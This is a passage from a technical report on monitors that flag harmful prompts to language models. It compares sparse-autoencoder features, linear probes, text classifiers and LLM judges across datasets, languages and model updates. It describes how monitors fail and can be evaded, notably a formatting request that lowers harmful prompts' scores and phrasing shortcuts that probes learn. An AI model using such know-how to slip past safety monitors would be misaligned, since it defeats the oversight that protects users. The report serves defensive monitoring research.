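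The loss function shows when training will drop a signal. Take a feature whose direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with the others, and let s be the strength of the signal along it. The SAE's best value for the feature minimizes

(s − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = s − λ/2 if s is greater than λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. Weak signals disappear, and strong ones shrink by λ/2. Compared with leaving the feature out, the loss falls by (s − λ/2)² on each token where the signal is present. If that happens on a share q of the training tokens, the average benefit is

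q (s − λ/2)²

Requests for help with weapons are rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to have features for more common things instead. This may be why extra biology text improved Anthropic's features and extra chat data improved Google DeepMind's.

To measure the effect of the information the SAE loses, Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. On prompts like those in training, using the reconstructions lowered the AUROC by less than 0.003. On the final test, where the prompts differed from those in training, it lowered the AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the one they had trained further on chat.

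Bricken and colleagues also trained classifiers on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Where features had done worse than raw activations, adding the residual to the features closed the gap. A classifier that used only the residual did about as well as one that used the features. They suggest shrinkage as a possible reason. The formula above shows how this could work, since the SAE leaves an amount λ/2 of every active feature in the residual. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't shrink features in this way, so shrinkage can't explain all the results.

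*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that a linear function of the original activation can predict a large part of the residual, which is another reason to think the residual is more than noise.

Rahman also blames the reconstruction. Within a small set of directions related to safety, the second most important accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% in the residual. This fits the explanation, but the two percentages are shares of different totals. If the residual held only a tenth of all the variance in these directions, about two-thirds of the variance along the second direction would still be in the reconstruction, ignoring any overlap between the two parts.

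Lost information probably explains only part of the larger gaps. Smith and colleagues' reconstructions reduced performance by less than 0.05, while three of Rahman's gaps are above 0.2. The two studies used different data and SAEs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

### Concepts that don't fit in a few features

Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few features, which fits the pattern across studies. A handful of features was enough for toxicity and nearly enough for harassment, but one feature couldn't fit even the training data for harmful intent. Whether a request is harmful depends on its topic, purpose and level of detail, and on what the labelers wanted to forbid.

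Smith and colleagues also point out that an SAE may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as real signs of harm. A sparse classifier may then select either. For example, if every harmful training prompt is an instruction and many harmless ones are questions, the classifier may select a clean feature for question marks because it predicts the training labels well.

A feature that detects the right concept can still be too narrow. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. When a classifier depends on a few features, a gap like this in one of them can make it much less accurate. A linear probe on raw activations can instead spread its weight over many related signals.

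The SAEs may also have learned poor directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with a known dictionary. Given the true dictionary, a slow search method found the right concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. Given a dictionary learned by an SAE, the same method did little better than the SAE's own encoder, so the learned directions were the main problem.

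### Why features can beat a linear probe in principle

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. A linear classifier on the features can still beat a linear probe on the activations, but only if the encoder or the pooling rule is nonlinear. With a linear encoder and average or last-token pooling, the classifier's output would be a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe could learn exactly the same formula.

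But the encoder is not linear, because it replaces negative values with 0. Suppose that prompts are harmful when the activation along some direction is above 1 or below −1. A linear score along that direction can only rise or only fall, so no threshold on it flags both groups of harmful prompts without also flagging the harmless ones between them. With sparse features, one feature could be active only above 1 and another only below −1, and a threshold on their sum would flag both groups.

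Pooling after the encoder makes a second difference. For example, prompts A and B might each have 100 tokens. Prompt A mentions a pathogen twice, and prompt B mentions a pathogen once and a way of spreading it once. Each mention scores 1 and every other token scores 0.

| Pooling | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the token scores | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest token score | 1 | 1 |
| Highest value of each feature, then the sum | 1 | 2 |

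Only the last method separates the prompts. Real activations are more complicated, because later tokens can carry information about both mentions, which a probe can use.

Tillman and Mossing's results suggest that pooling matters more than the nonlinear encoder. Their classifier did just as well when they took the maximum of each feature's value before setting low values to 0. At that stage, the values are plain weighted sums of the activations. But taking the maximum of the raw activation entries made their probes worse, so the benefit came from combining a good set of directions with maximum pooling.

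A developer can get the same benefit without an SAE. MultiMax, a probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini, also takes the highest value along each of several directions and adds those values, but it learns the directions from labeled examples, while an SAE learns them from ordinary text. This also helps explain why the features won on 19.6% of tasks at first, but on 8.7% once the raw activations had an attention probe.

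Barin-Pacela and colleagues make a more general argument for nonlinear methods. A model may represent far more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, so the concepts overlap. With a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 entries to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many models have around 4,000 entries per vector, which by these rough figures is enough for a nonlinear method but not for a linear one.

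In practice, the advantage has been tiny so far. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the researchers' slower method for learning a dictionary averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. None of the tasks involved harmful requests, and the test texts resembled the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better dictionary would help against new jailbreaks.

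### Which conditions favor each side

Features are most likely to work well when the harm is a fairly simple concept, the evidence is spread over many tokens, and the SAE was trained on plenty of similar text. Anthropic's bioweapons classifier met the last two conditions, and OpenAI's harassment classifier seems to have met all three. A single feature can also be useful when the training labels contain systematic mistakes.

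The evidence on translated and encoded prompts is mixed. Classifiers using Anthropic's features did better on them than classifiers using raw activations, but the "living room" feature failed in French, and Tillman and Mossing's features transferred poorly from English to other languages. Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond to the same concept in several languages, so the outcome may depend on which features the classifier uses.

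Raw activations are the safer choice for a broad category like harmful intent, particularly if the operator expects new jailbreaks or has only a general-purpose SAE. They are also better when the developer can train an attention probe, because that removes much of the advantage features get from pooling. If there are few labeled examples and the operator has the resources to run one, a suffix probe is better than a feature classifier.

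Sparse features can be useful even when a different classifier is used to flag prompts. Rahman recommends flagging prompts with a linear probe on the raw activations, then running the SAE only on the flagged prompts to help explain why they were flagged.

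## Performance on new inputs and new models

Most of the scores so far were measured on one version of a model and one collection of prompts. Once a monitor is in use, it receives inputs that its developers never tested, and the company keeps updating the model. Either change can make the monitor worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model update can also leave that ability intact but make the monitor's threshold wrong.

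### Probes that detect phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging results on new inputs. They tested seven open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's final-layer activations at the last token, using one harmful and one harmless dataset with at most 500 prompts each. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

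The classifiers did far worse on other datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on two other sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench. The classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of these prompts. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B caught nothing in HarmBench but flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset. A lower threshold could not have fixed this, because the classifier gave those harmless prompts higher scores than every harmful one.

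The form of the prompts may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly instructions. A classifier could do well in training by treating questions as harmful and then miss AdvBench's harmful instructions.

To test whether the classifiers relied on phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognized only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This is strong evidence that phrasing mattered, although some rewrites were odd. The replacements suggested in GPT-4o's instructions included "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

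A method that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training data, so this result shows that words alone can separate those datasets. It doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right on at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could recognize many harmful requests that probes on their own activations missed. The four datasets did not include the rewritten prompts, so it is unclear whether the models would also have classified those more accurately than the probes did.

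### Why other probes did better

Much of the difference between these results and more favorable ones comes from the training data. Fomin also read the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a single token near the end of the prompt, but trained on many datasets, leaving out only the one being tested.

| Harmful training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
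| ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Fomin's mixture | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

Training on the mixture helped the probe catch more harmful prompts with fewer false alarms. Detection on AdvBench probably improved so much because the mixture contained similar collections of plain harmful requests, including HarmBench. The probe still missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts, so it is not a reliable monitor.

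A classifier trained on more datasets can also learn shortcuts. Eleven of Fomin's datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could predict the label by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time. The AUROC was above 0.99 for all four main models when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but between 0.829 and 0.920 on unseen datasets. Fomin tried seven standard methods for reducing this gap, and none came close to closing it.

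Sparse features did worse than raw activations on Llama in this study, but on Gemma-3-27B they classified 76.2% of prompts from unseen datasets correctly, compared with 68.3% for raw activations. Both figures depend on a fixed threshold, and the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.920, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of its low accuracy.

Text classifiers also miss some kinds of harmful input. At a false positive rate of about 3%, Meta's Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests in Fomin's collection but only 29% of jailbreaks. The probe caught 65% of the plain requests and 60% of the jailbreaks, at a slightly higher false positive rate.

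*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and hard negatives, safe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, it includes questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. On kinds of prompt absent from training, these probes had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best classifier that saw only the text. Activations therefore add information when the label isn't clear from the words alone. On prompts from other benchmarks, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

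The probe that Smith and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Its training data also included hard negatives, which Wang and colleagues did not use.

Pooling seems to matter less. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested last-token probes and four pooling designs on unseen datasets. On average across their published results, pooling raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 0.01 on Qwen3.5-9B. On Gemma-4-12B, the effect ranged from a 0.01 decrease to a 0.02 increase, depending on the design. These prompts were short chat messages, and pooling matters much more on long inputs.

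### Adding a classification instruction

Tillman and Mossing's suffix probes, which read the activations after an added question, did well on GPT-4o. David and Fomin tested whether a suffix helps detect attacks from datasets not used in training. They used nine datasets with harmful prompts and three open models.

The instruction adds about 29 tokens, and the software later discards the added computation so that the reply doesn't change. The table shows the change in a last-token probe's AUROC, in points.

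| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the classes are called. The gains were largest on datasets where the probe had done poorly. Qwen had the least room to improve.

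Class names matter more at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the average share of harmful prompts caught from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma, and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. The A-or-B instruction lowered the average to about 23% on Llama. The malicious-or-benign instruction did not help on every dataset. On one dataset of prompt injections, it lowered the share caught on Qwen from 14.9% to 0.5%. Even the best of these probes missed about half of the harmful prompts on average.

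Added text also helped probes that pool over all tokens, but its content mattered less. At each model's main layer, the fact about the ocean raised the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points across the three models and four pooling designs, and the malicious-or-benign instruction raised it by 1.7. An operator with a pooling probe should therefore compare any proposed instruction with irrelevant text of the same length. David and Fomin also report early evidence that wording tailored to one kind of attack does worse on others.

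### New languages

Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic text using SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers trained on English still worked on Spanish, Russian and German text, but their F1 scores were 15% to 20% lower than those of classifiers trained on the target language.

Judging from the published overlap scores, two languages typically shared only about two to eight of their 20 most useful features, so a short list of features chosen on English text may transfer poorly. Using all the features reduces this risk but makes the monitor harder to inspect. Features and raw activations performed almost equally well, with average F1 scores of 0.794 and 0.792 respectively at the middle layer tested.

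### When the guarded model changes

A text classifier or LLM judge that reads only the user's input does not need updating when the model it guards changes. A monitor that also reads replies may need retesting, because the new model may write differently.

A probe depends on the activations of the model it guards. If a new model's activation vectors have a different length, as when Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the old weights can't be used. The developer has to run the stored examples through the new model, choose a layer, fit new weights and set a new threshold. The labels remain valid, so this takes far less work than building the first probe.

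Fine-tuning a model usually doesn't change the number of dimensions in its activation vectors, so the old probe still produces scores. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them without retraining after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, lowered it by about 0.04 to 0.06. About 45% of the probes on fine-tuned models lost at least 0.05 AUROC.

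Performance fell most for probes for private information and least for probes for whether the model would refuse. Duan's totals imply that at least half of the harmfulness probes on fine-tuned models lost 0.05 or more. Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the activations usually still contained the information.

Smaller changes in how a company runs the model usually have little effect on a probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or numerical precision altered fewer than one in 1,000 probe verdicts on prompts.

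Other studies found that probes rank prompts well even after major model updates. The XSTest probes worked on two kinds of successor to the models they were trained on: chat models and models trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in these successors, but AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. A 35-degree rotation alone would leave 82% of the separation along the old direction (cos 35° ≈ 0.82), which can be enough to rank the prompts.

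Pooling may explain the difference, since Duan's probes read only the final token while the XSTest probes averaged the last eight, but the updates also differed. In a more extreme case, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. Few such measurements exist so far, and those for harm probes described here come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial models.

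### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested the probes' thresholds as well as their ranking of prompts. They trained linear probes on the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 public model updates. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

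The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell to less than a tenth in another.

| Update | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 1% to about 0.05% | 74% to 37% |

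The first update would have overwhelmed an operator with false alarms. The second halved the monitor's detection rate, but it would have looked like an improvement to anyone who counted only false alarms.

For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every harmful and harmless score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold now flags 15% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores accounted for most of the changes in false positive rates that they measured.

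Most of the failures came from updates that turned base models into chat models. Moving from one chat model to the next may cause smaller changes, since only three of the nine updates in the group that mostly started from chat models had a large effect. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

Safety training can also greatly increase the false positive rate. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on Alpaca's general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target.

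### Repairing a probe without new labels

If the ranking is still good, the developer can keep the probe and reset its threshold. This requires only stored harmless prompts. The developer runs them through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 such prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where they tried it. After the large Mistral update, however, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update, because resetting a threshold can't repair a worse ranking.

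A second method translates the new activations into the old ones. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation vector x′ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then computes

s = w · (A x′) + b

Duan tested this on 216 combinations of probe and update. The update did enough damage to need repair in 111 of them, and in all 111 the method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. A company must keep the old model or its stored activations to use the method.

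The translated scores may still need a new threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, one common way of fitting A left every false positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5, although the ranking remained good. Another way worked better, but the rate was still off by that much in 13 of 27 cases.

Developers can also try to build a probe that is less sensitive to updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each activation vector by its angles to the vectors of a fixed set of "anchor" prompts. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the vectors together. According to Shire and Kim's summary, this method reduced the change in AUROC after updates.

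### Moving a feature monitor

A feature monitor has more parts to check. Even if the old SAE still runs on the new model's activations, some features may fire on different things, so their names and weights may be wrong. If its activation vectors have a different length, the developer needs a new SAE, new names for its features and a new classifier. Training the SAE can be a large job, as it was for GPT-4o.

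How well an SAE works after its model is fine-tuned depends on the model. *Linear Probes Transfer* summarizes two studies that applied SAEs trained on base models to chat models. The first replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral-7B, the base-model SAE preserved 98.85%, almost as much as an SAE trained on the chat model (99.01%). On a small Gemma model, the base-model SAE reconstructed activations poorly. The second study found that reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse and that the SAE's features fired in different patterns.

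These studies did not measure how well a monitor would detect harm with the old features. Published tests of complete feature monitors before and after an update seem to be very rare. A developer should at least rerun the labelled examples and check the features with the largest weights.

### Using a fixed second model

A company can avoid all these repairs by running a separate open model on each input and attaching the probe or SAE to that model. The company never has to update this second model, so the weights, features and names stay valid when the guarded model changes. The method also works for a company that rents a closed model, and Fomin recommends it for that case.

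The drawback is that a second model must now run to produce the monitor's activations. Since computation per token grows with the number of parameters, running a 2-billion-parameter model alongside a 100-billion-parameter one would add about 2% to the computation needed to process inputs, and an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 8%. If the probe reads a layer two-thirds of the way through the second model, the software can stop there and save a third of this added computation. The company also needs memory for the second model, which must accept inputs as long as those the guarded model accepts.

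A small model may also contain too little information for a probe to detect harmful inputs well. In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, probes on Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.845, while probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma had AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.920. These models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause. On one set of attacks hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools, the probe on the smallest model caught none, while the probe on Llama caught 98.9%.

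Gallifant and colleagues offer some indirect support for using a small second model to monitor a larger one. They used features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat version would answer factual questions correctly. The small model's features worked nearly as well as the larger model's own. This classifier read the small model's activations throughout, so the result does not show features transferring from one model to another, though people sometimes cite it that way. It also predicted correct answers rather than harmful requests.

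### New policies and new kinds of misuse

Changes in policy favor different designs from changes in the model. The table lists the main work for each.

| Design | New guarded model | New policy | New kind of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | None if it reads only inputs | New or relabelled examples, then retraining | Examples of the misuse, then retraining |
| LLM judge | None if it reads only inputs | Edited instructions and new tests | Often only new tests, sometimes edited instructions |
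| Probe | New weights and threshold, or only a threshold after a small update | Relabelled examples and a quick refit | Examples of the misuse and a quick refit |
| Feature monitor | Possibly a new SAE, names and classifier | Different features, or relabelled examples and a refit | An existing feature if there is one, otherwise new SAE training |

An LLM judge is the easiest detector to change, but editing its instructions can have unexpected effects. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of judging instructions, and it caught between 11% and 93% of attacks hidden in outside data such as emails, depending on the set. The version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. A company should keep labelled prompts for testing its judge, even if the judge needs none for training.

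Most of the work in training a text classifier or probe is producing the examples. Anthropic's method of generating examples from written rules reduces this work. Once the examples exist, fitting a linear probe takes minutes, while retraining a language model takes much longer.

In Fomin's tests, the probe was much more accurate on a new attack when its training data included examples from the same source. Adding them raised its accuracy from 79% to 99.5% on a large set of attempts to extract a secret password from a model, and from 69% to 94.5% on a set of prompt injections. Some of the improvement may come from recognizing the dataset's style, so an attacker who writes differently could still evade it.

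Developers can change a feature monitor very quickly when the right feature already exists. For example, if a rule blocks any prompt that activates one of five features, a developer could remove a feature from the rule in a minute. But a new weapon or fraud scheme is less likely to have a clean feature of its own.

### Noticing a problem when labels are scarce

After a model update, the simplest check is to score the stored harmless prompts again and count how many are flagged. Shire and Kim tested this across many layers of their models. It detected 94% of the large shifts, where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised false alarms in 11% of the other cases. A check for large drops in AUROC detected only 2% of the large shifts. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected 97% of them but raised false alarms in almost half of the other cases.

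The stored set has to be large enough to measure a change in the false positive rate. If the threshold gives a rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags only about one of 1,000 harmless prompts, which is too few. The company also needs a stored set of harmful prompts, because it can't measure detection on harmless ones. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* recommends comparing verdicts on individual prompts as well as total accuracy, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

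Stored prompts don't reveal a change in what users send. For that, an operator can watch the share of traffic that the monitor flags:

flag rate = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Here q is the share of inputs that are harmful, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 harmful ones, a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% raises about 1,090 flags. If the FPR doubles, the total rises to about 2,090, which is easy to notice. If the monitor starts missing half of the attacks it used to catch, the total falls by only 45, little more than the normal random variation of about 33.

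Reviewing flagged prompts shows how many are false alarms, but finding missed attacks is much harder. In the same example, ten harmful prompts pass unflagged among nearly a million. A reviewer who read 10,000 random unflagged prompts would most likely find none of them. Reviewers can find more by checking prompts just below the threshold or prompts that a different kind of monitor flags, although attacks that evade both monitors will still be missed.

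Automatically adjusting the threshold so that the monitor always flags the same share of traffic may make it miss more harmful prompts when the harmful share rises. Shire and Kim tested a similar rule, which kept the old threshold's rank among the scores of recent traffic, by simulating an update during which the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%. The rule raised the threshold because high scores had become more common. On one dataset, the monitor then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts, compared with at least 35% when Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts.

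## What a person can check

If a monitor blocks the student's question about ransomware, it may have reacted to the request itself, to the word "ransomware", or to something irrelevant like the layout of the pasted article. Accuracy figures don't distinguish these cases. A reviewer may want to know which cues the monitor relies on in general, why it flagged this prompt, and how to keep it from repeating the mistake. A design can answer one of these questions well and another badly. For example, an LLM judge can give a reason for each verdict in plain English, but nobody can list the cues it relies on in general.

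| Design | Cues it relies on in general | Why it flagged one prompt | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Tests on edited prompts | Changes in the score when words are deleted | Add counterexamples and retrain |
| LLM judge | The instructions, which it may not follow | A written reason, which may not be the real one | Edit the instructions and retest |
| Probe | The texts that score highest | Often a score per token | Add counterexamples and refit |
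| Feature monitor | A list of named features and their weights | The features that fired and how much each counted | Remove a feature and refit |

A tester can check a monitor of any design by changing one thing in the prompt and scoring it again. If the score drops when the tester deletes the article's headings, the headings affected the score. This requires no access to the monitor's internals, but the tester has to guess which cue to change, and features are useful mainly because they suggest good guesses.

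### The academic formatting cue

The best example comes from Anthropic's bioweapons study. Among the most important features in their classifiers, Bricken and colleagues often found one with a large negative weight that fired on instructions for formatting an academic paper. It fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of its activity came from harmless prompts. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, but anyone could exploit it to lower a harmful prompt's score by asking for an abstract.

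The researchers tested the cue by adding each of three short formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts from the training data, which gave 900 altered prompts. The feature classifier had rated the originals as very likely harmful, but it rated almost all the altered versions harmless, and so did the classifier trained on raw activations. The raw-activation classifier had evidently learned the same cue, but it had no list of features in which a person could have found it.

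The researchers also looked for a weakness using raw activations alone. They took the activation entries with the largest weights, read the texts where those entries were highest, and found polite closing phrases. Adding these phrases to the harmful prompts changed few verdicts. The comparison is a bit unfair because ranking texts by the whole probe's score would have been a stronger baseline than using single entries.

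### Finding faults with a plain probe

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single feature with an ordinary linear probe on a dataset of human and AI-written text. The feature separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When the researchers ran the linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also scored highest on punctuation, so inspecting the probe could have revealed this flaw in the dataset too.

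This is a good reply to one of the main arguments for features. Smith and colleagues had used a question-mark feature to discover that only their harmless data contained questions, and they doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They now think the simpler method would probably have worked for them too.

However, in the cases that Kantamneni and colleagues describe, the researchers first found the fault through the features and then confirmed it with the plain probe, when they already knew what to look for. A probe also has only one direction. If it relies heavily on punctuation and slightly on academic formatting, the list of top-scoring texts may reveal only the punctuation. Features can show several cues separately, and the public website Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and example passages for many of them.

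A developer can look for such faults without an SAE for the guarded model. As Smith and colleagues point out, the faults are in the data, so features from any suitable open model can expose them. Fixing the data helps any monitor the developer trains on it.

### How a feature monitor's score adds up

Suppose a feature monitor uses three features, each either on (1) or off (0). The weights are +2 for a dangerous agent, +1.5 for a request for a procedure, and −2.5 for academic formatting, with a constant of −2:

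p = σ(2 × agent + 1.5 × procedure − 2.5 × formatting − 2)

In one harmful prompt, a user asks for a procedure involving a dangerous agent, formatted as a journal article. All three features fire, the sum is −1, and the probability of harm is 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor doesn't flag the prompt. A reviewer can see that the formatting feature lowered the sum by more than the agent feature raised it. Without the formatting weight, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82, so the monitor flags the prompt.

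Removing the weight also affects harmless prompts. Suppose a history student asks for an essay in academic format about the same agent, with no procedure. The prompt's probability of harm rises from 0.08 to 0.50, which is the threshold. The bad cue had been preventing some false alarms, so after removing it, the developer should refit the other weights and reset the threshold.

A probe has no such list, but it can often show where in a text its score rises. *NExT-Guard* (2026) does the same with features by highlighting the tokens on which unsafe features fire. The paper reports that in several examples the highlights matched the unsafe content, while a version of Qwen3Guard trained on token labels intervened too readily. Highlights from probes or features can fall after the harmful words, because later tokens carry information about earlier ones.

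### Removing a cue

Bricken and colleagues removed the academic formatting feature from their classifier and retrained it. Performance fell on the synthetic datasets where the formatting mostly appeared in harmless prompts, and hardly changed on the human-written prompts. A developer who looked only at the usual test scores might have put the faulty cue back. A better test would include harmful prompts with academic formatting and harmless prompts without it.

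Removing suspicious features doesn't always help much. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which feature probes had done badly with altered test prompts. For each task, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then trained probes on only the top-ranked ones. On two tasks, using one feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, they report a rise of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight features, which would make sense only if the score had fallen.

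Even on the first two tasks, the gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the altered prompts, so irrelevant cues were apparently not the main problem. Some relevant features stopped firing, as the "living room" feature did in French.

A cue can also survive the removal of its feature, because an SAE sometimes splits one concept between several features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked fine alone, and one of the experts in the study noticed the split only by comparing the two. If a developer removed one half of a split formatting cue, retraining could give the other half more weight. Such splits seem uncommon, since the experts' final counts put between 18 and 57 of 16,384 features in this category.

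Developers usually correct a probe or text classifier by adding counterexamples. They could write a few hundred harmful prompts with academic formatting, add them to the training data, and retrain the monitor. This works without interpretable features if somebody knows that formatting is the problem.

### Small decision trees

A person can't understand a classifier with 1,000 features as easily as one with three weights. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt using a short series of questions about it. Their simplified example has two levels and uses three features: one for dangerous pathogens, one for airborne spread, and one for keeping a pathogen viable. The answer to each question determines the next one.

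The tested trees had up to five levels, and so at most 31 questions. Any one prompt passes through at most five of them, so a reviewer can follow the whole path to a verdict. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, although those built on features were more accurate than those built on raw activations. One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a tree discards information. In the simplified example, the thresholds were close to 0, so each question mostly tested whether a feature had fired at all.

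Bricken and colleagues suggest decision trees for cases where ease of understanding matters more than performance. This is rarely the case for a monitor that screens millions of prompts, because a small rise in its false positive rate affects thousands of people.

### Explaining a probe with features

A developer who wants explanations has to choose whether the interpretable classifier should also make the decision. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, keeps SAE features in the classifier that makes the decision because people can inspect them, although raw-activation probes predicted better on every reported measure for both models tested.

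Rahman proposes InterpGuard, a system that separates detection from explanation. A linear probe on raw activations flags prompts, with an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets not used in its training. The system then runs an SAE on the flagged prompts and shows the reviewer the Neuronpedia descriptions of the features with the highest values. Running the SAE only on flagged prompts saves computation and keeps the probe's accuracy.

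According to Rahman, 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their top ten features. This doesn't show that the concept caused the flag, because the probe never reads the features. A prompt about malware will usually activate a malware feature even if the probe flagged it for its punctuation. The student's harmless question would probably activate the same feature, so the explanation of a false alarm could look as convincing as that of a correct flag.

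The 98% figure also needs a comparison with harmless prompts. If a third of the features that reach a top-ten list had safety-related names, and features appeared independently of one another, about 98% of lists would contain at least one such feature by chance (1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). The real share may be much lower, but the 98% figure means little unless we know that share.

For a linear probe that reads one activation vector, it is possible to calculate how much each feature contributed. The SAE splits the vector x into a constant c, the features' directions d_i scaled by their values f_i, and a leftover part r. The probe's score before conversion to a probability is then

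w · x + b = (w · c + b) + Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · r

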